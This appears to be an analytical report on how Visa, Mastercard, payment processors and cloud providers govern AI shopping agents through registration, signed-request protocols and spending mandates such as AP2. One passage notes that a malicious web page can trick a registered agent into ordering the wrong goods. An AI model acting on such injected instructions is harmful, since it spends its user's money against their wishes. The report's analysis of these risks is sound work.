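# Payment networks and cloud providers as private regulators of AI agents

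## How agents pay and run, and what would make a company their regulator

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions on a person's or firm's behalf. By late 2026 agents can book flights, order goods from online shops, pay for other companies' software services and work for long stretches on rented computers. They do this on systems that private companies own. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard connect banks, route card payments and set the rules for them. Payment processors such as Stripe and PayPal handle payments for merchants and add their own conditions. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) rent out the computers, and firms such as Cloudflare screen the traffic that reaches websites. If any of these companies turns an agent away, the agent may be unable to pay, run or open a shop's page.

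Whether this makes the companies regulators depends on how far their rules reach, who has to follow them and whether those people could go elsewhere. The power to say no isn't enough. A shop that makes customers leave their bags at the door also sets and enforces a rule, but nobody calls it a regulator. These questions already arise with an ordinary card payment.

### One card purchase

A customer buys a $60 kettle from an online shop by typing in a card number. The customer is the cardholder and the shop is the merchant. The cardholder's bank, called the issuer, supplied the card under a licence from the card network (UK Payment Systems Regulator, *Market review into the supply of card-acquiring services*, 2021). The merchant's bank, called the acquirer, collects card payments for the shop. A payment processor usually sits between the shop and the acquirer, and the card network sits between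 the two banks.

The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Card Swipe Fees and Routing Restrictions*, a briefing for US legislators, calls this a four-party system, counting only the cardholder, the merchant and the two banks. In a three-party system, the network is both issuer and acquirer.

The shop sends the payment request to the acquirer, which passes it over the network to the issuer. The issuer checks that the customer has the money or credit, then approves or refuses the payment. Mastercard describes the same steps for a card tapped on a store terminal, and they take seconds. The banks settle with each other later. If the customer disputes the payment, the banks apply the network's rules to decide whether to reverse it (a chargeback).

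### How the network's rules reach the merchant

The shop that sold the kettle has probably never signed anything with Visa. CMSPI (2025), a payments consultancy that likens the networks to referees, writes that merchants in a four-party system deal with their customers and their acquirer and generally not with the network. Visa says its rulebook governs its "financial institution clients" and refers merchants to their acquirer agreement for further requirements. The rules still bind the shop, because Visa requires the acquirer to include certain terms in its contract with the shop.

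The April 2024 edition of the Visa Core Rules (Visa, 2024), published before Visa had products for AI agents, sets out this chain. An acquirer must have an agreement with every merchant whose payments it accepts. That agreement must oblige the merchant to follow Visa's rules on accepting cards, managing risk and processing transactions. It must also give Visa the right to limit or end the agreement, although the contract is between the merchant and the acquirer. If Visa bars a merchant, the acquirer must drop it by a date Visa names or risk a financial penalty, which Visa calls a "non-compliance assessment". An acquirer risks the same penalty if it signs up a merchant Visa has barred, or that merchant's known principals, so a barred business cannot simply change banks.

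Many small shops reach an acquirer through a payment facilitator, a processor that takes on merchants under its own agreement with the acquirer. The shop's contract with the facilitator also includes Visa's required terms.

Visa also tells acquirers which merchants to admit. Before signing, the acquirer must make sure the merchant is financially responsible and does nothing that "could cause harm to the Visa system or the Visa brand". A bank would check a merchant's finances anyway, but harm to a brand is a much vaguer standard, and a lawful business could fail it.

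Network rules require some refusals, but they also limit when companies can refuse. With some exceptions, a merchant that takes Visa must accept every Visa card properly presented to it. An issuer generally may not block all payments from one place or one type of merchant.

### The same purchase by an agent

Suppose the customer now tells an agent to find a kettle for under $60 and buy it. The agent runs on a rented cloud server, because the job may take hours and must continue when the customer's laptop is shut. It sends each web page to an AI model, which works out what to click. It pays with a token, a substitute for the card number that can be limited to one agent, merchant, amount or period. The payment still travels from acquirer to network to issuer, but more companies are now involved.

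| Company | Its part in the purchase | How it could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Supplies the model that chooses the agent's actions | Cuts off the agent's access to the model |
| Cloud provider | Rents out the server | Suspends the account under its acceptable-use policy, the part of its terms that lists what customers may not do |
| Traffic-screening firm | Checks visitors before they reach the shop's site | Blocks the agent as a bot |
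| Merchant | Takes the order | Bans agents in its terms, or cancels the order |
| Payment processor | Passes on the payment and may supply the agent's wallet | Closes the wallet or the merchant's account, or stops the payment as suspected fraud |
| Acquirer | Submits the payment to the network | Declines to submit it, or drops the merchant |
| Card network | Routes the payment and may supply the token | Withholds the token, or denies agent registration, its approval for an agent to transact |
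| Issuer | Approves or declines the payment | Declines it |

Visa has built one such point of refusal into a product. Visa (2026) announced a pilot of Intelligent Commerce Connect in April 2026, with AWS among the partners. It gives agents a single connection for making payments and merchants a single connection for accepting them. The platform replaces the card number with a token and, according to PaymentsJournal, checks that the agent is within its user's limits before passing payment credentials to the merchant. The platform also handles other networks' cards, so Visa could check a payment before a rival network processes it.

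Many agents face a different control first. In *Agentic BFCM* (2026), its running count of agent orders over Black Friday and Cyber Monday, the fraud-prevention company Forter distinguishes two ways of checking out. Some agents use a commerce protocol, where the store hands the agent its checkout. Others fill in the forms on the store's ordinary web pages, as a shopper would. Across Forter's merchants, agents placed 15% of their orders through store pages in the week of 7 September and 80% in the week of 23 November. Between those weeks, in September, Meta introduced Muse, an agent that uses store pages. By late November, Muse was placing 53% of the agent orders that Forter saw.

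An agent placing an order of that kind has to get past the site's bot defences before payment begins. Visa's rule that merchants must accept every card is little help here, because the site blocks the agent before it can present a card.

### How much agents buy, and how far people trust them

Headlines about AI shopping mix orders that an agent places itself, purchases that a person makes in the usual way after clicking through from a chatbot, and sales in which AI played some smaller part. Only the first kind requires an agent to go through the chain of companies above.

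By that measure, the trade is tiny. Stripe recorded $20 million in orders by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to New York Times reporting cited by Landymore (2026) in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*. Over the same days in 2025, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds, two thousand times as much. Stripe's figure excludes agent purchases that other processors handle, so the true total is higher. Ndidi Oteh, who heads Accenture Song, a marketing arm of the consultancy Accenture, put agents' share of US Black Friday and Cyber Monday purchases at under 1%, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*.

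Spending through agents at Stripe reached 115 times its level of 1 September, an annual rate above $1 billion, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026). Stripe's figure of $20 million in four days is consistent with this, since it would come to about $1.8 billion over a year. But a holiday weekend is a poor guide to a year, and the multiple is large partly because agents bought so little in September. Travel made up more than 40% of agent spending in early and mid-November, and retail made up 63% on Black Friday. A third of that day's agent shoppers were using an agent for the first time, and some purchases exceeded $10,000, according to Faisal's *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* (2026).

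Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders over the holiday weekend as in the 2025 peak season, with an average order of $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. It doesn't give the number of orders, and it sells merchants tools for telling good agents from bad ones. Muse, the largest source of these orders, was showing each purchase to its user for final approval when *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) described it in September. If it still does, a person approved many of the orders counted as agent orders.

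AI-assisted browsing is much further along. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that clicks from AI services to US retail sites that day were up 91% on a year earlier, and that those visits were 72% more likely than others to end in a purchase. These shoppers use a chatbot's advice but make the payment themselves. Even this traffic is growing from a low base. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain that put AI assistants at less than 1% of retailers' web traffic.

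Surveys show the same gap between advice and payment. In *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*, Bisaha (2026) reported that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their shopping over the holiday weekend, according to the National Retail Federation, a US trade body. Wahba reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions. Sataua reported research commissioned by the payments company ACI Worldwide, in which only 7% of fashion shoppers in the US and UK would let an AI assistant buy without their approval, even under conditions set in advance. That result may not apply to routine purchases such as printer ink, since many people enjoy choosing clothes.

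The caution is reasonable given how agents perform now. Wahba wrote that when Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 trips each, only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Still, Oteh thinks agents could make 10% of holiday purchases next year.

Payment companies are already trying to set the rules for agents' purchases. Phil Bruno, ACI Worldwide's strategy chief, told Sataua that the card companies were in "a land grab for infrastructure standards" and that the winners could keep the trade in their own systems for decades. ACI sells payment software and has a stake in the outcome, but his point about timing is fair. The rules are taking shape while agents' purchases are still a tiny share of spending, and they will be harder to change once shops and banks have built around them.

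### Private regulation and a test for it

In private regulation, companies or associations set, monitor and enforce the rules instead of a public authority. Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that the design of software constrains people much as law does, so whoever writes the code also regulates. For example, if an agent's payment token fails above $60, the agent cannot break the spending limit because the payment does not go through.

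In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied the private bodies that write international accounting and product standards. They found that writing these standards was political as well as technical, and that firms with early information and well-organised national representation got more of what they wanted.

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) describes regulation that passes from a regulator through an intermediary to its target. The acquirer closely fits the role of intermediary, since it writes Visa's rules into the shop's contract and has to cut the shop off when Visa says so.

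A company counts here as an effective rulemaker for AI agents if it meets six conditions:

1. It sets a rule that agents, or the people and firms behind them, have to follow.
2. It detects breaches of the rule.
3. It penalises breaches, for example by a fine, a suspension or expulsion.
4. It settles disputes about the rule.
5. Those bound by the rule have no practical alternative to the company.
6. No public authority sets the rule or readily overrides it.

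The test applies to one rule at a time, so a company may pass it for one rule and fail it for another. Visa's treatment of merchants illustrates the conditions. Visa writes the rules, monitors merchants for disputes and fraud, and can have a merchant expelled. On some questions, such as which country a merchant's outlet belongs to, Visa's decision is final under its rules.

Many strict companies, including the shop with the bag rule, don't count as regulators because their customers have alternatives. The card networks are harder to avoid. Visa and Mastercard account for 99% of debit and credit card payments in the UK, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. Its 2025 final report, quoted in BRC's *PSR publishes its final report*, found that other payment methods do not effectively restrain the two networks' fees. That evidence is about merchants and fees, however, and an agent's user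 may have ways around a network even if merchants have none. If Visa refuses the agent, the user could try a Mastercard, have the agent pay in a stablecoin (a digital token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar) where the shop takes it, or complete the purchase themselves.

For a public authority, "readily" means using powers it already has, without a new statute. Visa generally forbids merchants to add a surcharge for paying by card, except where the law requires that they be allowed to. Visa itself also detects and blocks card payments in countries under comprehensive US sanctions, but it fails the test for that rule because the Office of Foreign Assets Control, the US Treasury's sanctions agency, sets it.

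## How card networks decide which agents may pay

Card networks' rules assume that either the customer or the merchant starts each online payment. In a cardholder-initiated transaction, the customer takes part at the moment of payment. In a merchant-initiated transaction, the merchant charges a stored card later, under permission the customer gave earlier, as with a monthly subscription. If an agent buys a kettle while its user is asleep, the purchase fits neither class well. Visa and Mastercard have responded by requiring agents to register with them, which also lets the networks decide which agents may pay.

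### A purchase that neither the cardholder nor the merchant starts

The class of a payment determines what proof of consent the banks expect. A merchant-initiated payment has to refer to an earlier payment that the customer made. Visa links the two with an Original Transaction ID and tells merchants that issuers can use it to confirm the customer's consent. Mastercard uses a similar Trace ID, according to the US law firm FBT Gibbons.

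Suppose a user asks an agent to watch the price of a kettle and buy it when it drops below $60. Three weeks later the agent finds one at a shop the user has never visited. The payment can't be merchant-initiated, because the user has no earlier purchase at that shop for the ID to refer to. Treating it as cardholder-initiated is awkward, because the cardholder isn't there to confirm it. If the agent instead stops at the checkout and asks the user to approve the order, the payment is an ordinary cardholder-initiated one, even though the agent found the kettle.

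Buying through an agent differs from online and mobile shopping, where a person still pressed the button and the issuer could ask them to prove who they were. Olaseni Alabede, a vice president of product at Visa, plays this problem down. He said in PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use Trust and Identity to Build Agentic Commerce* that acquirers should treat agents as "just another channel", as they once treated online and mobile shopping. The comparison is fair as a description of how the money moves.

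### Identity checks for a person at a screen

The card issuer usually checks an online shopper's identity through a system called 3-D Secure before approving a payment. In the EU and the UK, the law requires strong customer authentication for many online payments. The customer must pass two different kinds of check, based on something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) or something they are (such as a fingerprint). Card payments usually meet this requirement through 3-D Secure.

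FBT Gibbons explains why agents tend to fail at checkout. The issuer's system receives up to 150 pieces of data about the purchase and the device, such as the browser's settings, the device's location and the way the shopper types. If these look normal, the issuer accepts the shopper's identity without asking for more. An agent on a rented server looks unusual because its internet address belongs to a data centre and nobody is typing or touching a screen. The issuer's system then sends a challenge, such as a passcode by text message. The agent has no phone or fingerprint, so the payment times out.

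An agent could forward the challenge to its user, but a user who delegated the purchase to get on with something else may not see it in time.

There are two partial ways round this. A merchant or payment platform can start the authentication itself when the cardholder is absent, if it can link the payment to a permission the cardholder authenticated earlier. The second is an exemption for secure corporate payments, which covers virtual cards and cards held by third-party agents. FBT Gibbons points out that the exemption was meant for company purchasing departments, and that approval rates for both methods vary with how strict each issuer's checks are.

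Visa's newer approach checks the user's identity when they instruct the agent rather than at the time of purchase. The user sets up a passkey, a credential stored on a phone or computer and unlocked with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. When the user asks the agent to buy something, Visa uses the passkey to authenticate the instruction, so the agent can shop later without anyone at the screen.

In July 2026 Visa (2026) announced that agents had made live purchases this way from independent merchants in Europe. More than 30 issuers, including Barclays, ING and Revolut, took part with four merchants, according to *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter from TinyFish, which sells web-agent software. TinyFish also says the passkeys meet the EU's requirements for strong customer authentication. They prove less than a check at the till, because they confirm that the real cardholder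 gave an instruction but not that the cardholder ever saw the kettle.

### What Visa's rules have required since April 2026

Visa wrote agents into its rulebook in the spring. Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, date the new framework to 18 April. It creates a role called the agentic payment provider, meaning the platform through which a user places orders by agent. Two law firms and TinyFish have described what a provider must do:

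- register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, enforce spending controls that match it and keep records of each transaction (Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026))
- verify identity in the way the specifications for Visa Intelligent Commerce, its platform for agents' purchases, lay down, and pay with the token that Visa supplies (FBT Gibbons)
- keep order confirmations for 120 days, and have the cardholder acknowledge responsibility for the agent (TinyFish).

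According to TinyFish's *Four Stories About the Same Purchase*, the provider supplies the token and the details of the instruction but does not authorise or settle the payment. The cardholder is responsible for what the agent does "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Visa has thus kept its two existing classes of transaction and, for the purpose of responsibility, treats the agent's purchase as one the cardholder initiated.

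Visa normally publishes a new edition of its rules each April and October, so details of the spring text may have changed since. Visa also leaves some security and competitive information out of the public edition.

Goodwin reads the networks' new rules and guidance as partly an attempt to slow adoption by making users define what they are delegating and making providers build controls first. A provider that complies will probably avoid network fines, but its customers can still sue it for exceeding their instructions, because a contract between Visa and its banks doesn't remove customers' claims against the provider.

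No US statute sets comparable requirements specifically for agents' payments. For now, Visa therefore meets two of the conditions for an effective rulemaker, because it sets the registration rule and no public authority does.

### Mastercard's requirements are in its products

Mastercard also requires registration, through a product called Agent Pay. Its Acceptance Framework starts with registering and verifying each agent before it may transact on the network, according to Digital Transactions' *Eye on Agentic Commerce*. Mastercard gives each agent a unique identity and has it pay with "agentic tokens". Mastercard reports that in New Zealand's first Agent Pay purchase, cinema tickets bought with a Westpac debit card, the issuer, acquirer and merchant could all see that an agent was paying.

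A later service, Agent Pay for Machines, handles small payments between agents. According to Nilson Report's *Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machine-to-Machine Payments*, Mastercard designs the protocol, writes the rules for admitting merchants, checks customers' identities and sets spending controls.

Mastercard's public Transaction Processing Rules didn't mention agents when FBT Gibbons compared them with Visa's April text. According to the firm, a bank that has to classify an agent's payment can look up a rule for Visa, but for Mastercard it has to work out an answer from older rules on stored cards, authentication and disputes.

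An agent's developer may notice little difference, since neither network will supply its agent tokens without registration. But Visa's rulebook sets out a contractual duty for its banks, while Mastercard can change a product condition without amending its operating rules.

UnionPay, China's largest payment network, has also released a protocol that covers agent registration, user identity and authorisation, and has used it to book a taxi in Hong Kong, Adams reports in *Visa expands agentic commerce; Revolut battles Italian regulators*.

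### How a company gets its agent approved by Visa

Visa's developer guide gives the fullest account of how a card network admits agents. Visa accepts two kinds of applicant. An Agent Provider runs a single branded agent and connects it to Visa directly. An Agent Enabler connects agents that belong to several other companies and manages their certification.

The applicant first builds its connection in a test environment, which takes about ten business days to set up. It then moves to a certification environment and then to live payments, and it needs Visa's approval at each step. It must also join Visa's token service, its passkey system and the Trusted Agent Protocol, which agents use to identify themselves to shops. It must register with the Visa Agent Registry Service so that Visa can check the agent's signature whenever the agent requests payment credentials.

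When an Enabler signs up another company, Visa requires that company's legal name, website, city, country and contact email. It also requires either a business number, such as a VAT number, or details of the company's relationship with an acquirer. None of the required fields covers which AI model the agent uses, how the company tested it or how often it buys the wrong thing.

Certification doesn't appear to fill that gap, because the guide describes it as confirming that the connection to Visa meets Visa's requirements. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes a separate "Know Your Agent" process, which vets AI partners so that consumers know who is acting for them. That too is mainly a check on the company. FBT Gibbons warns banks not to assume it covers more, since the model-risk rules that apply to regulated banks generally don't apply to AI platforms. An agent that performed as poorly as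 many did in Visa's own shopping trial could presumably still pass registration.

Visa has run a similar register for processors, gateways and other payment firms, which it confusingly calls "third party agents". Visa's *Third Party Agent Registration* says most of these firms need a sponsor, usually an issuer or acquirer, that is responsible for making sure they meet Visa's requirements. The guide for AI agents mentions no sponsor. Visa deals with Agent Providers directly, whereas it deals with shops through their acquirers.

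A company whose agent gets access through an Enabler is in a weaker position because it has no identifier of its own for requesting tokens. It therefore depends on the Enabler, much as a small shop depends on a payment facilitator. The Enabler spares a small developer most of the technical work, but if it ends the contract, the developer has to find another Enabler or apply to Visa directly.

### The Trusted Agent Protocol, step by step

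Approval is of limited use if shops can't tell an approved agent from any other bot. Visa published the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to solve this. It builds on Web Bot Auth, a general method for bots to identify themselves to websites, and on an internet standard for signing web requests.

The agent's operator holds a private key, which it uses to sign, and Visa's registry holds the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. A purchase then works like this:

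1. The agent opens a page on the shop's site and attaches a signature to its request. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the signature covers the shop's web domain, the operation the agent wants to perform, the time, a single-use session identifier, and labels for the key and the signing method.
2. A tag in the request marks its purpose. One tag is for browsing and another is for paying, as Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained* describes, so a shop can let an agent read product pages freely and still examine its payment closely.
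3. The agent can add information about the customer. This includes an identity token that Visa issues, along with device and location data. With the customer's consent it can also include an email address, phone number or loyalty number.
4. The agent can add payment information, including a hash of the payment credentials. A hash is a short code calculated from some data, and it comes out differently if anyone alters the data.
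5. The shop, or the company that delivers and screens its web traffic, looks up the agent's public key. It rebuilds the text that the agent should have signed and checks the signature against it. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* calls this the merchant's primary task.
6. The shop checks that the request is recent and that nobody has used it before. Mastercard, in its own guidance for merchants, adds tests that the customer and payment details belong to the same request and that the payment hash matches.

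A thief who copies a signed request gains little, because the signature works only once, at one shop and for one operation. A bot that uses the name of a well-known agent fails at step 5 because it doesn't have the private key.

If the signature fails, the shop knows only that it can't confirm the visitor is a registered agent. Visa's introductory guide doesn't prescribe a response, so the shop can block the visitor or treat it like any other unidentified traffic. It can't sensibly block every unsigned visitor, because human shoppers don't sign their requests.

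Visa also checks the agent's signature against the registry when the agent asks for payment credentials. An agent that fails this check gets no Visa token to pay with, even if the merchant is willing to accept it. FBT Gibbons adds that if the agent tries to spend more than its user allowed, the system rejects the payment before authorisation and keeps a record that the merchant can use as evidence.

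Visa's check determines whether the agent gets a token. The shop's check is optional, and a shop may still sell to the agent without it.

### The agent score and the directory

In June 2026 Visa (2026) announced an Agent Score and an Agentic Directory. Despite its name, Agent Score rates shops' websites, so that merchants can see whether agents are able to navigate them and complete a task. It doesn't rate agents, so a low score doesn't exclude any agent.

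The directory is relevant to admission because it lists agents and merchants that Visa has verified as legitimate. Each side can look up the other, which is useful to merchants and also to agents' users, since a fake shop can cheat an agent as easily as a person.

In the same announcement, Visa said it will assess how each token has been used since its creation and send issuers a signal, similar to a score, of how far to trust it. Visa also gives agents' purchases their own transaction identifiers, so that banks can apply different risk rules to them. Issuers might therefore decline more payments from an agent with a poor history even while it stays in the directory, and its developer might never learn why.

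The announcement gives no criteria for the directory beyond Visa's verification. Across the main schemes, a developer can find out more about how to get in than about what it will pay or how it might lose its place:

| Scheme | Who is admitted | What the network asks for | Cost | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa Intelligent Commerce, with the Trusted Agent Protocol | Companies that run agents or connect other companies' agents | Company details, certification, security compliance and agent registration | No price in the developer guide | No procedure in the developer guide |
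| Visa's Agentic Directory | Agents and merchants | Verification by Visa | No price in the June announcement | No procedure in the June announcement |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | AI agents | Registration and verification of each agent | Nothing specific to agents in the public transaction rules, by FBT Gibbons's reading | The same |

Only the card network can stop an agent from using that network's tokens at every shop and with every bank, and it could do so by no longer recognising the agent's registration. An Enabler can drop only the agents it connects, and Goodwin notes that issuers may restrict or forbid their own customers' use of cards with agents.

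### Protection against fraud, or a choice of competitors

Visa argues that without registration, a merchant that can't identify agents must either block customers it wants or accept risks it can't measure. In *From bot to buyer*, Visa says that shopping by agents won't happen at all unless consumers, banks and merchants can trust the agents. Registration also links each agent to a named company. If an agent places hundreds of fraudulent orders, the banks know whom to ask, and the company can't just rename its bot and start again.

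Visa believes agents need to be checked even after they are first approved. Rubail Birwadker, a senior Visa executive, said in PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar* that there must be "continuous validation of agent behavior" because an agent may search, choose and pay at quite different times.

This argument is good for impostors but weaker for fraud that works through a genuine agent. If a malicious web page tricks a registered agent into ordering the wrong goods, the agent still signs the order correctly and the shop's check succeeds. In its published description of the protocol, Visa promises less fraud but gives no figures comparing registered agents with unregistered ones, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

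Critics are more concerned about who keeps the list. EMARKETER's *Visa’s agentic commerce hub positions the network as an agentic middle man* argues that Visa has to build new infrastructure to stay dominant and hold off competitors. FBT Gibbons asks whether the companies that control this infrastructure are exercising market power that antitrust law will eventually have to address. Visa announced its directory alongside a partnership with OpenAI, whose rivals also need Visa's approval for their agents. An agent that steered shoppers towards cheaper ways to pay would reduce Visa's revenue, but its developer would need the same approval to offer Visa as an option. FBT Gibbons cites no case of a network refusing an agent for such a reason. The concern is that a refused developer would find it hard to tell whether the decision was made for security or commercial reasons.

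The networks answer that the system is open. Visa says it is working with internet and payment standards bodies, although the first specifications apply only to its own network. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce* provides some evidence of openness, since it explains to merchants how to read the customer information in Visa's protocol and refers them to Visa's specifications. Open specifications let any shop check a signature, but Visa still decides whose keys go into its registry.

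The card networks' decisions about which agents may pay could also affect agents that never use a card. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) describes the protocols as converging on a model in which merchants accept trusted agents and continue to block unverified automation. If shops rely on the networks' lists to decide which agents to trust, an agent that only compares prices, or pays in stablecoins, may need a card network's approval to open a shop's page.

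For now, developers can often avoid registration. An agent can type its user's ordinary card number into a shop's checkout form, and the payment may look like any other online purchase. Visa's rules may require the company behind the agent to register, but Visa can't enforce them unless it notices the agent. Where the law doesn't require strong customer authentication, as in the United States, many purchases never go through the 3-D Secure checks that would reveal that the purchase came from a server in a data centre. Registration will become harder to avoid if issuers start declining these payments or shops start blocking the agents that make them.

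## How payment credentials limit what an agent may buy

Registration determines which agents may pay, but a registered agent can still buy the wrong thing. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a water filter for at most $40 within a week. An AI model can misread that instruction, so payment companies turn it into data that ordinary software can check before any money moves. Google, OpenAI with Stripe, and Mastercard have each published a way to do this, and the three methods record different parts of the instruction.

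### From a sentence to a mandate

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. The first version had three kinds. The user signed a cart mandate after seeing the final basket, or an intent mandate if the agent was to buy later without the user present. A payment mandate signalled to the card network and the issuer that an agent was involved.

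Version 0.2, released in April 2026, has two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers what it may pay and goes to the companies handling the payment. Each can be open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, covering a single, finished basket. A closed checkout mandate replaces the old cart mandate, and a pair of open mandates replaces the intent mandate. Google said the new version would let agents pay with no human present, for example to buy scarce tickets the moment they go on sale. At the same time, it handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards association.

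### The water filter, step by step

Say the user owns a filter jug. The agent has found three cartridges that fit it, at two shops, all priced above $40. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase could go like this:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate lists the three product numbers, a quantity of one and the two shops. The payment mandate sets a maximum of $40 and names the user's card. Both expire after seven days.
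2. The user reads these limits on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no AI model in it, and approves them with a fingerprint. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
3. The user gets on with something else. Four days later one shop cuts its price, and the agent fills a basket that comes to $36 with delivery. The shop signs a record of the basket.
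4. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate and signs both with its own key. Each contains a hash of the shop's record, which ties the payment to that basket.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks the signatures and the $40 limit, then supplies a token for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, which checks the product against the user's list. The shop's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this basket and takes the payment.
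7. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

If delivery had brought the total to $43, the credential provider would have refused to give the agent a token at step 5. The user may have meant $40 before delivery, but the limit applies to the whole payment.

A user who is present can skip the open mandates and sign for the $36 basket directly, though AP2's designers note that an ordinary online checkout would often work just as well. Either the shop or the credential provider can also require the user to be present, by returning an error that brings the user back to approve the final basket. The user can therefore stay away only if both companies allow it.

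### What a mandate can and can't express

The user asked for "a water filter", but the mandate lists three product numbers. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* can limit the goods only by listing acceptable merchants and acceptable product numbers. Neither list can include a condition such as "fits my jug" or "has good reviews". If a fourth suitable cartridge later goes on sale for $30, the agent can't buy it without asking the user again.

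The intent mandate of 2025 was looser. It could hold a product category, a condition such as refundability, and the agent's own plain-language account of what the user had asked for. These terms are closer to how people give instructions. But while a shop's software can check a product number exactly, somebody has to interpret these terms, for example by deciding whether a shower filter counts as a water filter.

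AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight limits, including the amount of each payment, a total budget, how often the agent may repeat a purchase, the dates on which it may pay, and which payees and cards it may use. The only required one is a reference that ties an open payment mandate to its checkout mandate. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows, but the expiry field is optional. The user approves the limits, but the agent drafts them, so the defaults depend on how its developer designed the app and the approval screen.

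Developers can also invent new limits, such as a rule that the goods be returnable. A company that doesn't recognise a limit must treat the purchase as failing the check. This is the safe choice, but it means every shop whose software doesn't yet support a new limit will turn the agent away, even if the limit is sensible.

AP2 defines the maximum in whole cents, so the $40 maximum is written as 4000. But the example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If two companies read the field differently, $40 could become 40 cents or $4,000.

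A mandate for one filter doesn't fully guarantee a single order either. After using an open mandate, the agent's own software is responsible for waiting for a signed rejection before trying it again. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject a second, overlapping purchase, but AP2 doesn't require them to. A faulty agent that got two orders accepted could spend up to $80 without exceeding the $40 limit on either one.

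### Who holds the keys and who sees the basket

At step 2, the user's approval can take two forms. In one, the user signs with a digital credential from an outside issuer that merchants trust, such as a bank or wallet company. The same credential works with many agents. In the other, the agent's own company signs after its app has shown the user the limits and obtained consent. This is simpler to set up, but each shop and credential provider then has to decide which agent companies it trusts. Well-known developers will earn that trust more easily than new ones. According to the 2025 text, companies were expected to start with hand-picked lists of approved agents, so a developer could need another approval besides the card network's.

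AP2 splits the user's data between the shop and the payment companies. The shop sees its own basket and the limits relevant to it, so it needn't learn which rival shop was on the list. The payment companies see the amount, the payee and the card, but only a hash of the basket. In a dispute, the hash lets them match the two records.

Companies can still agree to share more. The 2025 text allowed for issuers and networks to require extra details by contract, with the user's consent. EMVCo, the technical body behind the chip-card standards, has since released a draft framework for agents' card payments. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), it would let merchants, issuers and networks look up what the consumer had authorised, information they don't routinely exchange today. That might help an issuer spot a bad purchase, but it could also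 tell the bank much more about what its customers buy.

So far, these limits exist mostly in written specifications. In UCP, the shopping protocol that AP2 is designed to work with, mandates are used only if both the shop and the agent's platform support them. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) had to build their own system to test AP2 version 0.2 because they found no complete public deployment.

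### OpenAI and Stripe's token covers one checkout

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol starts much later in the purchase. Its *Delegate payment* describes a request with an "allowance" that specifies one merchant, one checkout session, a maximum amount, a currency and an expiry time. According to the protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the buyer saves a card in ChatGPT, and the merchant's payment processor receives the card details with the allowance. The processor returns a single-use token, which OpenAI passes to the merchant to complete the order.

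Stripe calls its version a shared payment token. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes the token as a limited reference to a payment method stored in the agent's Stripe account. Stripe offers it only in private preview. Other processors can issue similar tokens, and Adyen, a Dutch payment company, already documents the same allowance fields.

The token can't be issued on the day the user asks for the filter, because the allowance has to name a checkout session. It is issued on the fourth day, when the agent has a basket, and might allow up to $40 at that shop, for that checkout, until the evening. The one-week deadline and the choice of three cartridges stay in the platform's own records. The processor could stop a $43 payment, but it couldn't tell that the user had wanted a water filter and got a kettle descaler. Under AP2, the shop could check the product against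 a list the user had approved, but here it relies on the platform having understood the request.

The allowance also has no field for whether the user was present, so the platform decides when to ask for confirmation. Merchants can still accept or decline orders agent by agent or transaction by transaction, according to Agentic Commerce Protocol.

The simpler design is stricter in one respect. It requires an allowance, and Adyen requires the allowance to include a maximum amount, whereas an open AP2 mandate doesn't need a maximum. Each token also works only once, so an agent needs a second token to order a second filter.

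### Mastercard separates the token from the proof

Mastercard uses an agentic token to make the payment and a separate record called Verifiable Intent to prove what the user authorised. Legal Context Protocol, an unofficial guide, describes a changing verification code that lets shops accept the tokens through ordinary card fields, without new software. This is a practical advantage over AP2, whose full set of checks needs the shop's cooperation.

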